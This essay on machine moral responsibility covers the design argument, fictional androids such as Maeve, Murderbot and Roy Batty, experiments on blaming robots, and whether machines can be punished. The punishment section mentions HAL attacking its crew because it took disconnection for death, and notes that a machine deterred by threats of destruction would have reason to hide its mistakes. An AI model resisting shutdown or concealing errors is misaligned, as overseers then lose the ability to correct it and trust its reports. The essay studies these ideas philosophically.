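Simon Courtenage defends the design argument by comparing machines with companies, which people also set up for a purpose. We hold a company responsible when it dumps chemical waste in a river, although the company itself has no feelings. He therefore needs to explain why design excuses machines but not companies.

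Courtenage distinguishes limiting what someone can do from shaping how they choose. In Frankfurt's example, Jones can be responsible even though Black would not have let him do anything else, because Jones did what he wanted. But if Black had secretly altered Jones's beliefs and desires so that Jones could not conceive of an alternative, the choice would not have been Jones's own. Courtenage thinks designing a machine shapes how it chooses. The people who pay for the machine want some assurance that it will pursue their goal, and they get that assurance by deciding what it wants.

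A company's founders also give it goals. But the company contains people whose wills the founders did not design, and who can change its policies and articles for their own reasons. A machine's users and developers can alter it, but they are not parts of it. Random numbers do not free the machine from its design, because using them is part of that design. Rewriting its own code does not free it either, since it has to judge each change by the standards it started with.

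Hakli and Mäkelä disagree with Courtenage, who thinks the people inside a company make it responsible. They build on work in which Mäkelä argued that it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members keep control of everything it does. They think robots are better candidates for responsibility in this respect, because at some point a robot runs without continuous human control.

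Courtenage's comparison does show that it helps an agent to have some values its founders did not choose. A company gets these from its staff, and a machine might get them by learning from people who had no part in its design, as a child learns from neighbours and teachers as well as parents. Courtenage would say that the machine's original design still determines what it takes from them, but a child's inborn temperament does much the same, and so do the rules by which a company hires its directors. He also concedes that a design could be weak enough to leave a machine responsible, and gives the example of a robot told to make people happy, which has to find out for itself what that involves. He does not say how weak the design would have to be.

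### If human beings have no better claim

Pereboom concludes that nobody deserves blame. Someone who agrees with him can accept the design argument, but must then excuse the engineers as well as the android.

Libertarians can instead agree that Ernie and Plum are not responsible but hold that human beings often are, because earlier events do not determine everything we do. On their view, an android would need to make something like Kane's self-forming choices to be responsible, and those choices raise the earlier problem about chance again.

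### What a maker would have to do

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, uses this debate about human beings to answer Hakli and Mäkelä. Philosophers have replied to cases like Ernie's in several ways, and Gudmunsen argues that each reply allows people to design a responsible agent, so doing so is possible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Some replies constrain the designer more severely than others, so the difficulty depends on which reply one favours.

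A company that wanted its android night porter to be responsible would have to do different things under different theories. If Frankfurt is right, it could write the android's values by hand, as long as they were coherent and the android endorsed them. If responsibility requires being able to shed one's values, the company would have to let the android question any of them, including its concern for guests. If Mele's manipulated children are a good guide, the company could choose the android's starting values but should be wary of replacing them once it had begun to learn from its own conduct. A libertarian would ask for the most, because the company would have to leave some of the android's important choices undetermined. A follower of Pereboom would say that no porter, human or artificial, could deserve blame, and that the company should aim for one that listens to criticism and improves.

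Most of these demands conflict with what a hotelier wants to buy. An android that can stop caring about guests is a worse night porter than one that can't, and its maker will have trouble guaranteeing its behavior. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to build machines that, if the design argument is right, would not be responsible for their acts.

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), was more doubtful. It held that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because they are not autonomous, though some kinds of design might be exceptions, and it recommended letting artificial agents evolve instead. Evolution would remove the designer who intends the outcome. But a machine could be just as unable to give up an evolved goal, and on Hakli and Mäkelä's view that goal would be compelled whether or not anyone intended it.

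### Maeve on the train and Murderbot after the hack

The views give different verdicts on the two androids. Some depend on facts that the stories leave open.

| View | Maeve and the guards' deaths | Maeve leaving the train | Murderbot saving its clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Excused if she could not shed the wish to escape | Not responsible if she cannot shed her love for the girl | Not responsible if it cannot shed its concern for clients |
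| Frankfurt | Responsible if she was wholehearted | Responsible | Responsible if it was wholehearted |
| Mele | Probably excused | Open | Open |
| Courtenage | Excused | Not responsible, unless her design was weak | Not responsible, unless its design was weak |
| Altehenger and colleagues | Open to disapproval if she did not care about the guards | Open to approval if she cared about the girl | Open to approval if it cared about its clients |
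| Pereboom | Does not deserve blame | Does not deserve praise | Does not deserve praise |

Mele's four conditions do not strictly cover the escape, because Maeve was hardly responsible for the character she had before. Other people wrote the scenes she lived in, and the staff wiped her memory between them. She is more like Mike, who had never been responsible for anything before he acted on implanted values. The excuse holds only if she would otherwise have had no real chance of escaping. That is uncertain, since a saloonkeeper who remembered the guests killing her might well have wanted to leave without anyone's help.

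Whatever Maeve's responsibility, Ford has much less of an excuse, because he planned an escape past armed guards and could easily have foreseen that some of them would die. Whether he would have standing to blame Maeve for their deaths is a separate question.

When Maeve leaves the train, one desire that came from the park overrides another. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that this is no more her own act than the escape was. But she has examined only one of the two desires. Somebody secretly inserted the wish to escape, and when Bernard tried to show it to her, she broke the tablet. She knows that the girl is a machine and that a writer made them mother and daughter. She has even said aloud that it means nothing, and she goes back anyway. Few human parents have examined their love for their children as closely. If Maeve's love is not her own because she didn't choose it and cannot get rid of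 it, then neither is theirs. So it seems reasonable to hold her more responsible for getting off the train than for the deaths on the way to it.

Murderbot's case depends on how firmly its loyalty is fixed. It keeps rescuing its clients, even though it complains about them and would rather watch serials. This might suggest a built-in concern that it cannot shed. But it walks away from Mensah, whom it likes best, so its concern does not control everything it does. Nobody planned its taste for serials, from which it learned much of what it knows about how people treat one another. By the end of the book it has some values that its makers did not choose, which Courtenage thinks only a company's members can provide.

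Murderbot also has fewer excuses than it had before the hack. If a client died because it was watching a serial instead of the perimeter, it could not say that anyone had forced it. Hakli and Mäkelä might still excuse it by tracing the lapse to a desire it could not shed, but we would not accept that excuse for simple inattention from a human guard who had always been easily bored.

In the sequel, *Artificial Condition* (2018), Murderbot knows that it once killed 57 people at a mine, but the company has wiped most of the memory. It goes back to find out whether it broke free in order to kill them or killed them because it had malfunctioned. It learns that sabotage code had taken over the mine's security androids. On nearly every view of responsibility, this clears Murderbot, because the killings did not come from any wish of its own, designed or otherwise.

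## Roy Batty: when the maker has wronged the machine

Murderbot has good reason to hate the company that built it and fitted it with a device for hurting it, but it never takes revenge. In Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), Roy Batty is a replicant, an artificial human produced by genetic engineering, who takes revenge by killing the man who designed him. He also kills people who never harmed him. His maker wronged him first, which might give him an excuse and might also affect who has the right to blame him.

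### What Roy and Frankenstein's creature do

The Tyrell Corporation makes replicants for forced labour in space colonies. The designers expected the newest models to develop emotions of their own after a few years, so they limited their lifespan to four years. Roy and several other replicants kill 23 people while escaping to Earth, where he hopes to find a way to live longer. J. F. Sebastian, a lonely genetic designer, takes Roy to the head of the company, Eldon Tyrell, who says that nobody can lengthen his life. Roy crushes Tyrell's skull. Sebastian runs, and the police later report him dead. Rick Deckard, who hunts escaped replicants for the police, kills two of Roy's friends. Roy chases Deckard onto a roof, but pulls him to safety when he is about to fall, and then dies.

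In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein builds a creature and runs away from it the night it wakes. It is gentle at first, but almost everyone who sees it attacks it or flees. It strangles Victor's little brother William and plants evidence on Justine, a servant, and a court hangs her for the murder. The creature tells Victor that "misery made me a fiend" and that it will be good again if he makes it happy. Victor starts to build it a companion but destroys the work, and the creature then kills his best friend and his bride.

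Roy's strongest grievance is against Tyrell, who designed him for slavery and an early death. If Roy had only threatened Tyrell to get a cure, that could be called a kind of self-defence. But Roy kills him after Tyrell has explained that there is no cure, so the killing is revenge. Killing Deckard would have been easier to justify, because Deckard was trying to kill him, but Roy spares him. Roy also kills Sebastian, who had given him shelter. Sebastian did some of the design work on replicants, but nothing in the film suggests that he decided how long they would live or what work they would do.

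The creature kills people Victor loves in order to hurt him, but it never kills Victor himself. It attacks William, a small child, when it learns that he is a Frankenstein. A grievance against one person may justify resisting that person, but it can't justify killing someone else. If mistreatment excuses what Roy did to Sebastian, it must be because of how the mistreatment affected Roy's mind.

### Watson on Robert Harris

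Gary Watson examined this kind of excuse in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. He starts from P. F. Strawson's view that we hold people responsible through attitudes such as resentment and indignation, which respond to the good or ill will they show. If someone falls on us because another person pushed him, we stop resenting him. We also suspend resentment towards small children and people with severe mental illness, even though they can be spiteful. Watson suggests that we do this because resentment is partly a message, and there is little point in sending it to someone who can't understand it.

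Watson tests this idea on Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978. Robert H. Wallace (2019) recounts in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil* that Harris and his brother took the boys' car to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys, and fifteen minutes later he was eating their lunch and mocking his brother for feeling too sick to share it. Other prisoners on death row planned a party for the day he died.

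Harris was born early, after his father kicked his pregnant mother in the stomach. His father beat him. His mother came to hate him and kicked him away when he tried to touch her. His sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the ten children, a boy who cried when Bambi's mother died. At 14 he went to a youth detention centre for stealing a car, where he was raped several times and twice attempted suicide.

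Watson thinks these facts leave us torn between sympathy for the child and hostility towards the man. Our thought about how Harris became a murderer is, in Watson's words, "not 'It had to be!' but, again, 'No wonder!'" Richard Holton points out in *Free Will XI*, his course notes on the essay, that the idea of resentment as a message doesn't seem to explain this reaction. Whether Harris can understand our resentment depends on what he is like now, not on his childhood.

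The case raises another problem for Strawson's view. Harris rejected other people's moral demands so completely that resenting him seems pointless. That would imply, absurdly, that being evil enough is an excuse. Michael McKenna answers that Harris must have understood moral demands, since he mocked them. Wallace agrees that Harris was blameworthy but thinks we may reasonably stop making demands of him, just as children eventually stop arguing with a player who always cheats and leave him out of the game.

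In *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, Craig Agule argues that the discomfort would remain even if we knew exactly how responsible Harris was. Blame and sympathy can both be fitting toward the same person, but they incline us to treat him in conflicting ways. The governor who refused Harris clemency said he felt great compassion for "Robert Harris the child".

### Whether mistreatment excuses Roy

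Our sympathy for Harris is mostly for the boy he had been, rather than the man who committed murder. Roy was never a child, and his makers had decided how they would use him before they made him. When he kills Sebastian, he is still a slave on the run with very little time left, so viewers who pity him and viewers who are angry with him are both responding to Roy as he is at that moment. The creature is closer to Harris, because it began kind and other people's cruelty changed it.

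Agule describes two ways a terrible past might reduce responsibility. It might have damaged abilities the person needs now, such as the ability to respond to reasons. Or it might have prevented the person from learning to see themselves as someone others can fairly praise and blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think children normally learn this from adults who treat them that way.

A lack of moral education is the better excuse for Roy, who is less than four years old and has spent most of that time under orders. But he admits to Tyrell that he has done "questionable things", which suggests that he does see himself as open to criticism. (Tyrell brushes the confession aside and praises his design.)

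Roy's rescue of Deckard also counts against excusing him for killing Sebastian. In *Gary Watson*, Michael Smith distinguishes people who lack self-control from people who have it but fail to use it, and thinks only those who lack it have an excuse. Roughly, people who have self-control but fail to use it would have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. Roy spares Deckard soon after killing Sebastian, even though Deckard has just killed Roy's friend Pris. This is fairly good evidence that Roy could have let Sebastian go, though he may have changed as he felt himself dying.

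Roy's mistreatment seems to reduce the blame for killing Tyrell, because almost anyone in Roy's position would find Tyrell hard to forgive. It does much less to excuse the killing of Sebastian. The excuse of Frankenstein's creature is weakest in Justine's case. It may have strangled William in a rage, but it was calm enough afterwards to plant the evidence on her.

### The standing to blame

Suppose a manager pressures a clerk into falsifying the cleaners' hours, and later scolds the clerk for dishonesty. The clerk did wrong, and the cleaners can resent it, but the manager has lost what philosophers call the standing to blame. People can lack standing because they are hypocrites, because they took part in the wrong, or because it is none of their business. The manager can still say truthfully that the hours are false, but he lacks the standing to demand an apology.

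Watson thinks Harris's childhood can make us feel that it is not our business to blame him, since we might have turned out the same with his upbringing. McKenna replies that, given who we are now, we could not become like Harris. Harris could still be blameworthy even if Watson's point meant that none of us had standing to blame him. Wallace explains that Strawson's followers cannot easily say this, because they think being responsible just is being an appropriate target of attitudes like resentment.

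Patrick Todd uses standing to argue against compatibilism in *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012). His argument concerns cases like that of Diana, the goddess who assembles Ernie so that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. If the act is wrong, the argument is roughly this:

1. Diana cannot blame Ernie for a wrong that she designed him to commit.
2. The best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy, although he meets every condition that compatibilists set.
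3. So meeting those conditions is not enough for responsibility, and compatibilism is false.

Compatibilists can reply that Diana lacks standing to blame Ernie because she intended him to do wrong. The manager can't blame the clerk either, though the clerk is plainly guilty. One way to test this reply is to ask whether the family of Ernie's victim could blame him. If they could, Diana's intention explains why she can't. But readers who already doubt that Ernie is responsible will say the family couldn't blame him either, so the argument is unlikely to change many minds about compatibilism.

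Ford, who planned Maeve's escape in *Westworld*, is in much the same position as Diana. He could not blame Maeve for the guards' deaths even if she deserved blame. Tyrell's company built Roy to fight, but Tyrell never intended the murders Roy committed as a fugitive, so he lacks standing for a different reason. He would be a hypocrite to complain that Roy treated his life as worthless, because he had treated Roy's life the same way. But he still had a right to live, and he could have called for help without hypocrisy. The colonists who lived off replicants' labour would also be poorly placed to lecture Roy about respect for life.

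Victor Frankenstein recognises the problem in his own case. When he meets the creature after William's death, he reflects that "I ought to render him happy before I complained of his wickedness". Victor is William's brother, which gives him a reason for blame that Tyrell lacks, and he might have recovered some standing to blame the creature by admitting his part in what happened. Instead he says nothing about the creature while the court condemns Justine, who could have blamed them both. On his deathbed he decides that his past conduct was not blameworthy.

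### Why blame is not a fixed sum

At the end of *Frankenstein*, the creature asks whether it is "to be thought the only criminal" when all humankind had sinned against it. It doesn't deny its crimes, and it is right that others did wrong too. But Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person can deserve more blame for a harm without another deserving less, though people often talk as if blame were a fixed amount to be divided. On his view, blaming Victor more doesn't require blaming the creature less. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is as responsible for his death as if the other had not fired.

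If two gunmen shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him, some philosophers think each gunman is less responsible for the death because he only contributed to it. On that view, his responsibility would be reduced just as much if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. The reduction depends on how much his shot contributed, whether or not anyone else is to blame.

Suppose the maker of the hotel android gave it the ability to feel pain, discovered that androids often attacked strangers after people had hurt them, and hid this from buyers. The hotelier lets drunken guests burn the android's hands with cigarettes because they spend a lot at the bar. One night a man who has never touched the android asks for his key. The android knows he is harmless and knows it could call the police about the burns, but it wants a guest to suffer, so it breaks his wrist. Assume the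 android meets every condition for responsibility and the burns have not damaged its self-control.

The maker is fully to blame for hiding the danger, the hotelier for allowing the torture, and the android for injuring an innocent man. The maker's dishonesty would have been just as bad if the hotelier had treated the android well, and the hotelier's cruelty just as bad if the android had never hurt anyone. If the burns *had* damaged the android's self-control, that damage would make it less to blame, whether the burns came from torture or a kitchen fire.

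Compensation is different because the victim's loss is a fixed sum. If the broken wrist costs the man $9,000, he shouldn't collect $9,000 from each of them, so a court may have to divide the sum among them. The maker's lawyers would then have a reason to emphasise everyone else's share, but a smaller payment would not make the maker's dishonesty less wrong.

### Whether a maker is like a parent

Roy calls Tyrell "father" in the 2007 version of the film, and Tyrell calls him the prodigal son. We don't usually blame parents for the crimes of their adult children, so a maker might hope to avoid blame for a machine's crimes.

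But parents choose much less than Tyrell did. They choose to have a child and, to some extent, how to bring it up, but ordinarily not its temperament, its strength or how long it will live. Sebastian ages too fast because of a genetic disorder that nobody chose for him, whereas Roy will die just as young because his designers decided that he should.

Victor is more like a parent. He chose the creature's enormous size and its features, but not its character. His worst failing was to abandon it, which parents can do too. Harris's parents treated their son far more cruelly, but they had not designed him. According to Agule, they had also suffered themselves, his father from shell shock from the Second World War and his mother from severe poverty in childhood. The film gives Tyrell no comparable excuse.

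Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't worried about what Ernie will do if she really gave him free will, and takes her calm as a sign that he is not free to do otherwise. A compatibilist could answer that she is calm because she knows him so well, just as List's friends know that he will order a soft drink, though he still chooses it. Roy's designers were so worried about what replicants might come to feel that they limited the replicants' lives to four years. That makes them more like parents who worry about what their children will do than like Diana, but their worry doesn't show that replicants have free will, since manufacturers also worry about faulty brakes.

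Designing someone is not wrong in itself. A company could give a replicant a long life and a cheerful temperament and then set it free, without wronging it. Parents who had a child in order to send it down a mine would wrong it much as Tyrell wronged Roy, even though they chose none of its genes. But a designer is responsible for more of the result than a parent is, because the designer chose more of it. A father is not usually at fault for his son's strong hands, but Tyrell's company made Roy strong enough to crush a skull and sold him as a soldier.

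## Robovie and later experiments: whom people blame

Viewers of *Blade Runner* may be angry with Roy for killing Sebastian, but they know they are watching an actor. Psychologists have tested how people react to a real robot that treats them unfairly, and have asked thousands of others whom they would blame if an imaginary machine caused harm.

### The scavenger hunt

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. It introduced itself, talked about bonsai trees, complimented the student and made a dry joke. Then it kept score in a scavenger hunt. A student who found seven items in two minutes would win $20. The researchers made the game so easy that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie always announced that the student had found five.

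The experimenter was out of the room, so students who objected had to argue with Robovie. According to Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, one of its replies was "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." The University of Washington reported in *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) that some students accused the robot of lying or cheating.

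In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. The interviewers also asked about a person who did the same thing and about a vending machine that failed to give change. On average, the students held Robovie less accountable than the person but more accountable than the vending machine.

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) explain in *Coding Manual for the Study* that someone in another room controlled Robovie's speech and movements, and that the interviewers eventually told the students this. The robot had no beliefs about the score, and the researchers had decided in advance that everyone would lose. So it is fairly clear that the researchers, not Robovie, were responsible for the unfair result.

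The study still shows how people react to a robot that seems to think for itself, but its sample of 40 students is small. The true share among similar students could easily be between 50% and 80%. "To some degree" also includes students who thought Robovie was only slightly accountable.

The interviews suggest that many students did not think blame requires feelings. Ackerman reports that only about 30% thought Robovie had emotions, so at least a third of the students must have held it accountable without believing it had any. About three-quarters thought they could forgive it, but some may have meant something closer to excusing it. One student compared it to forgiving a dog that has got mud all over the furniture, because you can tell yourself that it's just a dog.

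### Whether people care if the robot is conscious

Every student in the Robovie study met the same robot, so the study can't show which of the robot's features led students to blame it. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes a 2015 experiment by Joshua Shepherd in which people read about a humanlike robot called Sal that finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they had read that robots like Sal feel pain and emotions and consciously deliberate about what to do, but not if they had read that the robots do none of this.

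Nahmias and colleagues followed this up with two studies. In the first, 324 students read either about people or about robots so lifelike that you would need something like an x-ray to tell them from people. The robots and the people behaved the same way, for example apologising for a spilled drink and freeing a dog's trapped paw. The students still attributed less free will and less moral responsibility to the robots.

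In the second study, 278 students read about robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to. The students attributed more free will to the conscious robots, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. They did not hold the conscious robots reliably more responsible.

Shepherd may have found a stronger effect because his descriptions also differed in whether the robots consciously deliberated. Someone who reads that Sal never consciously deliberates might excuse him for that reason, whether or not he feels anything. In the later study, the robots without consciousness processed information and behaved just as people do. That makes it a fairer test of Véliz's claim that an agent without feelings is not responsible, and the results give her claim little support.

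The students' views on free will seemed to depend on emotion in particular. Those who thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride, attributed more free will to them. Once the researchers allowed for this, it made no further difference whether the description called the robots conscious. Believing that a robot could really hear music or smell food did not matter either. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that an agent seems free when things matter to it, and that androids in films like *Blade Runner* seem free once they appear to care what happens to them. But the students rated the robots' emotions and free will in the same survey, and some may have rated both highly because they found the robots more human.

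### Knowledge and the guilty mind

Legal responsibility usually depends on what a defendant knew or intended, and ordinary people seem to judge machines the same way. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions the season was dry and many people became ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

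What Jarvis knew explained about 22% of the variation in blame, after setting the other factors aside, while the kind of agent he was explained about 4%. People blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. They thought knowingly polluting the water was about equally wrong whoever did it.

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people say a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, as they might say that a car doesn't want to start. They asked whether Jarvis "knew" in inverted commas, or merely had information, that the water would be polluted. People who were speaking loosely should have preferred these weaker descriptions for the robot, but the participants did not. However, the story had already told them that Jarvis knew, so their answers may partly repeat what they had read. With a real machine, they would have to decide for themselves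 whether it knew anything.

Unexpectedly, when the robot knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if the villagers became ill than if the rain prevented any harm. They did not treat the employee or the company this way. The statistical evidence for this is weak, but if the effect is real, people might blame the hotel android more for grabbing at the guest and missing than for breaking his wrist. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when someone gets hurt, people look for a human being who is really responsible. But they did not ask how much the farming company that used Jarvis was to blame, so their data can't show whether people blamed the company instead.

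The earlier studies that Stuart and Kneer review do not consistently show whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, roughly 60–70% of people were comfortable blaming artificial agents, close to the figure for Robovie. In some of these experiments, a runaway trolley would kill several people unless someone diverted it towards one person. People blamed robots more than humans for failing to divert it, but less for diverting it. In a study of car accidents, people blamed AI drivers more than human ones, and the gap grew as the harm got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the unexpected result about Jarvis. When other researchers asked about real events, such as a bot posting hate speech, people usually found the machine less at fault than a human.

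### Wanting to punish a machine

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 people in the United States about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or on its own. Participants rated the agent on a four-point scale, which runs from 0 to 3 in this table of averages.

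| Judgement | AI program or robot | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much to punish it | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines moderately, though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They also doubted that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved. They mostly opposed giving machines property that a court could take away or physical independence that imprisonment would remove. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, gave similar results. Some philosophers worry about a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone suffer for a harm but there is no suitable target, and these answers suggest that people do have this desire.

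Participants tended to think that machines could learn from their mistakes, but those who thought so were no keener on punishment than the others. This counts against the explanation that people hoped punishment would reform the machine.

People may also want to retaliate before they have thought about it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a review of research on the desire to punish AI, describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of a fund. They were willing to give up some of their own money to make the computer get less too, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. The review interprets this as a conflict between what people do on impulse and what they think on reflection. This fits the doubts that Lima and colleagues found, and suggests that an angry reaction to a machine is poor evidence of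 what the person believes about it.

### How people divide the blame

Critics of the idea of free machines worry that companies will use it to escape blame. Lima and colleagues also asked about other parties, including manufacturers and supervisors, and participants thought all of them partly responsible. When a machine acted on its own rather than under supervision, participants blamed its supervisor less, but they blamed the machine, the manufacturer and the remaining parties more.

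So, like Zimmerman, people did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. It also makes some sense to blame a manufacturer more for selling a machine that can cause harm when nobody is watching it.

This is only somewhat reassuring, because participants rated each party separately and nobody was trying to persuade them. In a real dispute, a company's lawyers would emphasise the machine's independence, and jurors might have to decide how much the company should pay. The survey did not test whether people would still hold the company fully to blame under those conditions.

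All these experiments also took place before people routinely talked with language models. Someone who has argued with a chatbot at work may judge a machine differently from someone who has only read a paragraph about a robot.

### What such experiments can show

Experiments can test philosophers' claims about what people ordinarily think. Robert Sparrow, whom Stuart and Kneer quote, wrote that "we typically baulk" at the idea that machines could be morally responsible, but most of the students who met Robovie did not. Hakli and Mäkelä offered the design argument to explain why most people doubt that robots can be responsible, but it is not clear that most people do. People do hold robots less responsible than human beings, and that still needs explaining. Nahmias and colleagues also told some students that the robots learned from experience and others that programmers had put in everything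 the robots needed to know. This made no difference to how responsible the students thought the robots were. The result counts slightly against the design argument but does not test it directly, since engineers had designed the learning robots too.

Experiments also help predict behaviour. A hotelier who puts an android on the night desk can expect injured guests to be angry with the android, the manufacturer and her. A legislator might want to know this before deciding whom victims can sue.

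These experiments don't show who deserves blame. Even if 90% of people blamed the hotel android for the broken wrist, they might be wrong about whether it meant to hurt anyone or whether an agent without feelings can be responsible. Lima and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that machines should be punished, and acknowledge that people may need to learn to control their intuitions about machines.

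### Strawson's reply

P. F. Strawson's account of responsibility, which Watson tested on Robert Harris, gives public attitudes a more important role. In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture published in 1962, Strawson treated gratitude like resentment, since we feel grateful to someone who meant to help us, but not to someone who helped us by accident. He thought these responses are a basic part of having relationships at all.

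We can also step back from a relationship and see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson called this the objective attitude, and most people take it towards a vending machine without thinking about it.

Strawson's followers think that being responsible is just being someone it is appropriate to resent or thank. If they are right, there may be a reason to take the experiments more seriously. Banknotes are money because people treat them as money, and if responsibility works in a similar way, androids might become responsible once enough people resent and thank them as they do each other. Stuart and Kneer make a similar point when they describe blame as fundamentally a social phenomenon. They add that blaming machines could gain moral and legal significance by becoming widespread, even if it began as a mistake.

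One objection is that practices of blame can be mistaken. People once blamed women they called witches for failed harvests, and their resentment, however sincere, did not make the women guilty. A follower of Strawson can agree, because the women had not caused the harvests to fail, so the accusers were wrong by the standards of their own practice. The students' resentment of Robovie was likewise inappropriate even on Strawson's view, however many of them felt it, because resentment is a response to ill will and Robovie had no will of its own.

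Blood feuds are a harder case because a family that kills a murderer's innocent brother in revenge may know that he did nothing, so their mistake is not about the facts. Strawson's followers can still say that resentment normally responds to ill will, and the brother showed none. This seems right, but it makes ill will the standard and gives the community's approval much less weight. A survey can't settle whether the hotel android could show ill will or only behave as though it did, which is the same problem that came up with Ava.

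Strawson also argued that we could not give up resentment and gratitude altogether, even if philosophers proved that determinism is true, because human life depends on them. That argument does not yet apply to machines. People get by without resenting robots, so they can still decide whether to start, and ask what would justify it. The choice might be harder for people who had lived and worked with androids for years. Ackerman reports that after 15 minutes with Robovie, about three-quarters of the students thought it could be their friend.

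## The trial of Adam Link: whether a machine can be punished

Lima and colleagues found that the people they surveyed wanted to punish machines that caused harm but doubted that punishment would do any good. In a 1939 magazine story, a jury must decide whether a robot is guilty of murder.

### The case against Adam Link

Adam Link is a robot in a series of stories by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, writing as Eando Binder. He is 500 pounds of metal, but his maker, Dr Charles Link, has trained him carefully and he is not dangerous. *Like a Mirror Held Before Me* (Nicoll, 2017) recounts that Link dies in an accident at home and people immediately accuse Adam of killing him. In "The Trial of Adam Link", published in *Amazing Stories*, the jury does not accept that the death was an accident, according to *The Trial of Robot A-1*, an article about robot stories of the period. Adam is nearly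 condemned, but TV Tropes reports that he wins over his accusers by risking his life to save a girl from an oncoming car.

The rescue suggests that Adam cares about people and is safe to have around, but it isn't evidence of how Link died, since a murderer can also save a child. If the rescue was enough to change his accusers' minds, they were probably more worried about what he might do next than about what he had done.

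The blurb for a 1939 robot story described its hero as "on Trial for His Life–But the State Claimed He Didn't Have One!" If a machine has no life to lose, it is hard to see what a court would take from it by destroying it.

Adam is innocent, so nobody should punish him. But suppose he had killed Link on purpose, because Link planned to sell him, and had met every other condition for responsibility. A court would then have to decide whether anything it could do to him would be a punishment.

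### Repair, retraining and shutdown

To punish someone is to deliberately impose a harm or loss on them because they did wrong. Repair is not punishment. An engineer replaces a pressure sensor in the hotel android because it is faulty, and would do so even if the android had never hurt anyone. Retraining usually isn't punishment either. Whether shutdown is punishment depends on the reason for it. A company that switches off every android of one model after a fire is protecting its customers, while a court that destroys Adam for murdering Link is at least trying to punish him.

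Whether a machine is a suitable subject for punishment depends on what the punishment is for. Retribution means giving wrongdoers the suffering or loss they deserve, in proportion to the wrong. It requires that Adam be to blame and that something can be bad for him. If he has feelings, prison could be as bad for him as for a human. If he has none, the court could still stop him from doing what he wants. A believer in retribution might think that is enough, since a painless execution is a severe punishment even though the prisoner feels nothing. But the executed prisoner loses years of experiences, whereas an unfeeling Adam would lose only the chance to pursue his aims, and Véliz would deny that this could matter to him.

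Deterrence requires less, because a machine that can predict a penalty and weigh it in its decisions can respond to a threat without feeling anything. But engineers who can make an android avoid penalties can probably also make it avoid killing people, which would be simpler. Threats can also backfire, because any machine that cares enough about its survival to be deterred by the threat of destruction also has a reason to hide its mistakes. HAL attacked its crew partly because it thought disconnection was death. Destroying an expensive android might deter its owner, but a court could do that with a fine.

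Retraining seems ideal if the aim is reform, but it could happen in two very different ways. Someone might explain to Adam why he was wrong to kill Link, and he might change his mind. Or engineers might replace his values overnight, as the dean's brainwashers replaced Beth's. The Adam who woke up would be safer but would not have learned anything. Replacing an android's values is maintenance unless the android is a responsible agent, in which case it could be worse than prison, and calling it repair would hide the harm.

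A criminal sentence can also be a public statement that the act was wrong. The philosopher Zac Cogley mentions in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that medieval courts executed pigs for murder and condemned a rooster to death for laying an egg. The spectators may have understood the message, but the pigs did not. A court could condemn anything if the message were only for spectators, but if it is also meant for the offender, Adam has to be able to understand it.

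Locking up a machine to protect the public requires only that the machine be dangerous. A court could have locked Adam up for this reason even if it believed he was innocent, much as doctors quarantine people who have done nothing wrong.

### An android with a backup

Suppose the hotel android deliberately kills a guest on Friday. A court orders its destruction, and the android goes into a furnace. But the company then loads Thursday's backup of the android's mind into a new body and sends it back to the hotel.

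If the restored android is the same one, the court has erased a few days of its memory, which is a very light sentence for murder. If it is a different one, the murderer is gone and an innocent android has taken its place. But the new android has the same character as the one that killed the guest, and might do the same thing.

Forgetting a crime does not normally clear a person. A man who commits a murder and then loses his memory in a car crash is still the man who did it. The backup is more like a twin with an identical upbringing, and we don't punish people for their twin's crimes even if we are sure they would have done the same. If the android had already planned the killing on Wednesday, the backup would have the same plan but would not have carried it out.

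Copies made after the crime are a stranger case. If the company duplicates the android on Saturday, both copies remember deciding to kill the guest. Blame does not have to be divided between them, so there seems to be no reason to halve each one's sentence. But two full sentences for one murder seem too many, and the company could add a third by making another copy. Theories of what people deserve were developed for people with one life each, and it is not clear what they imply about copies.

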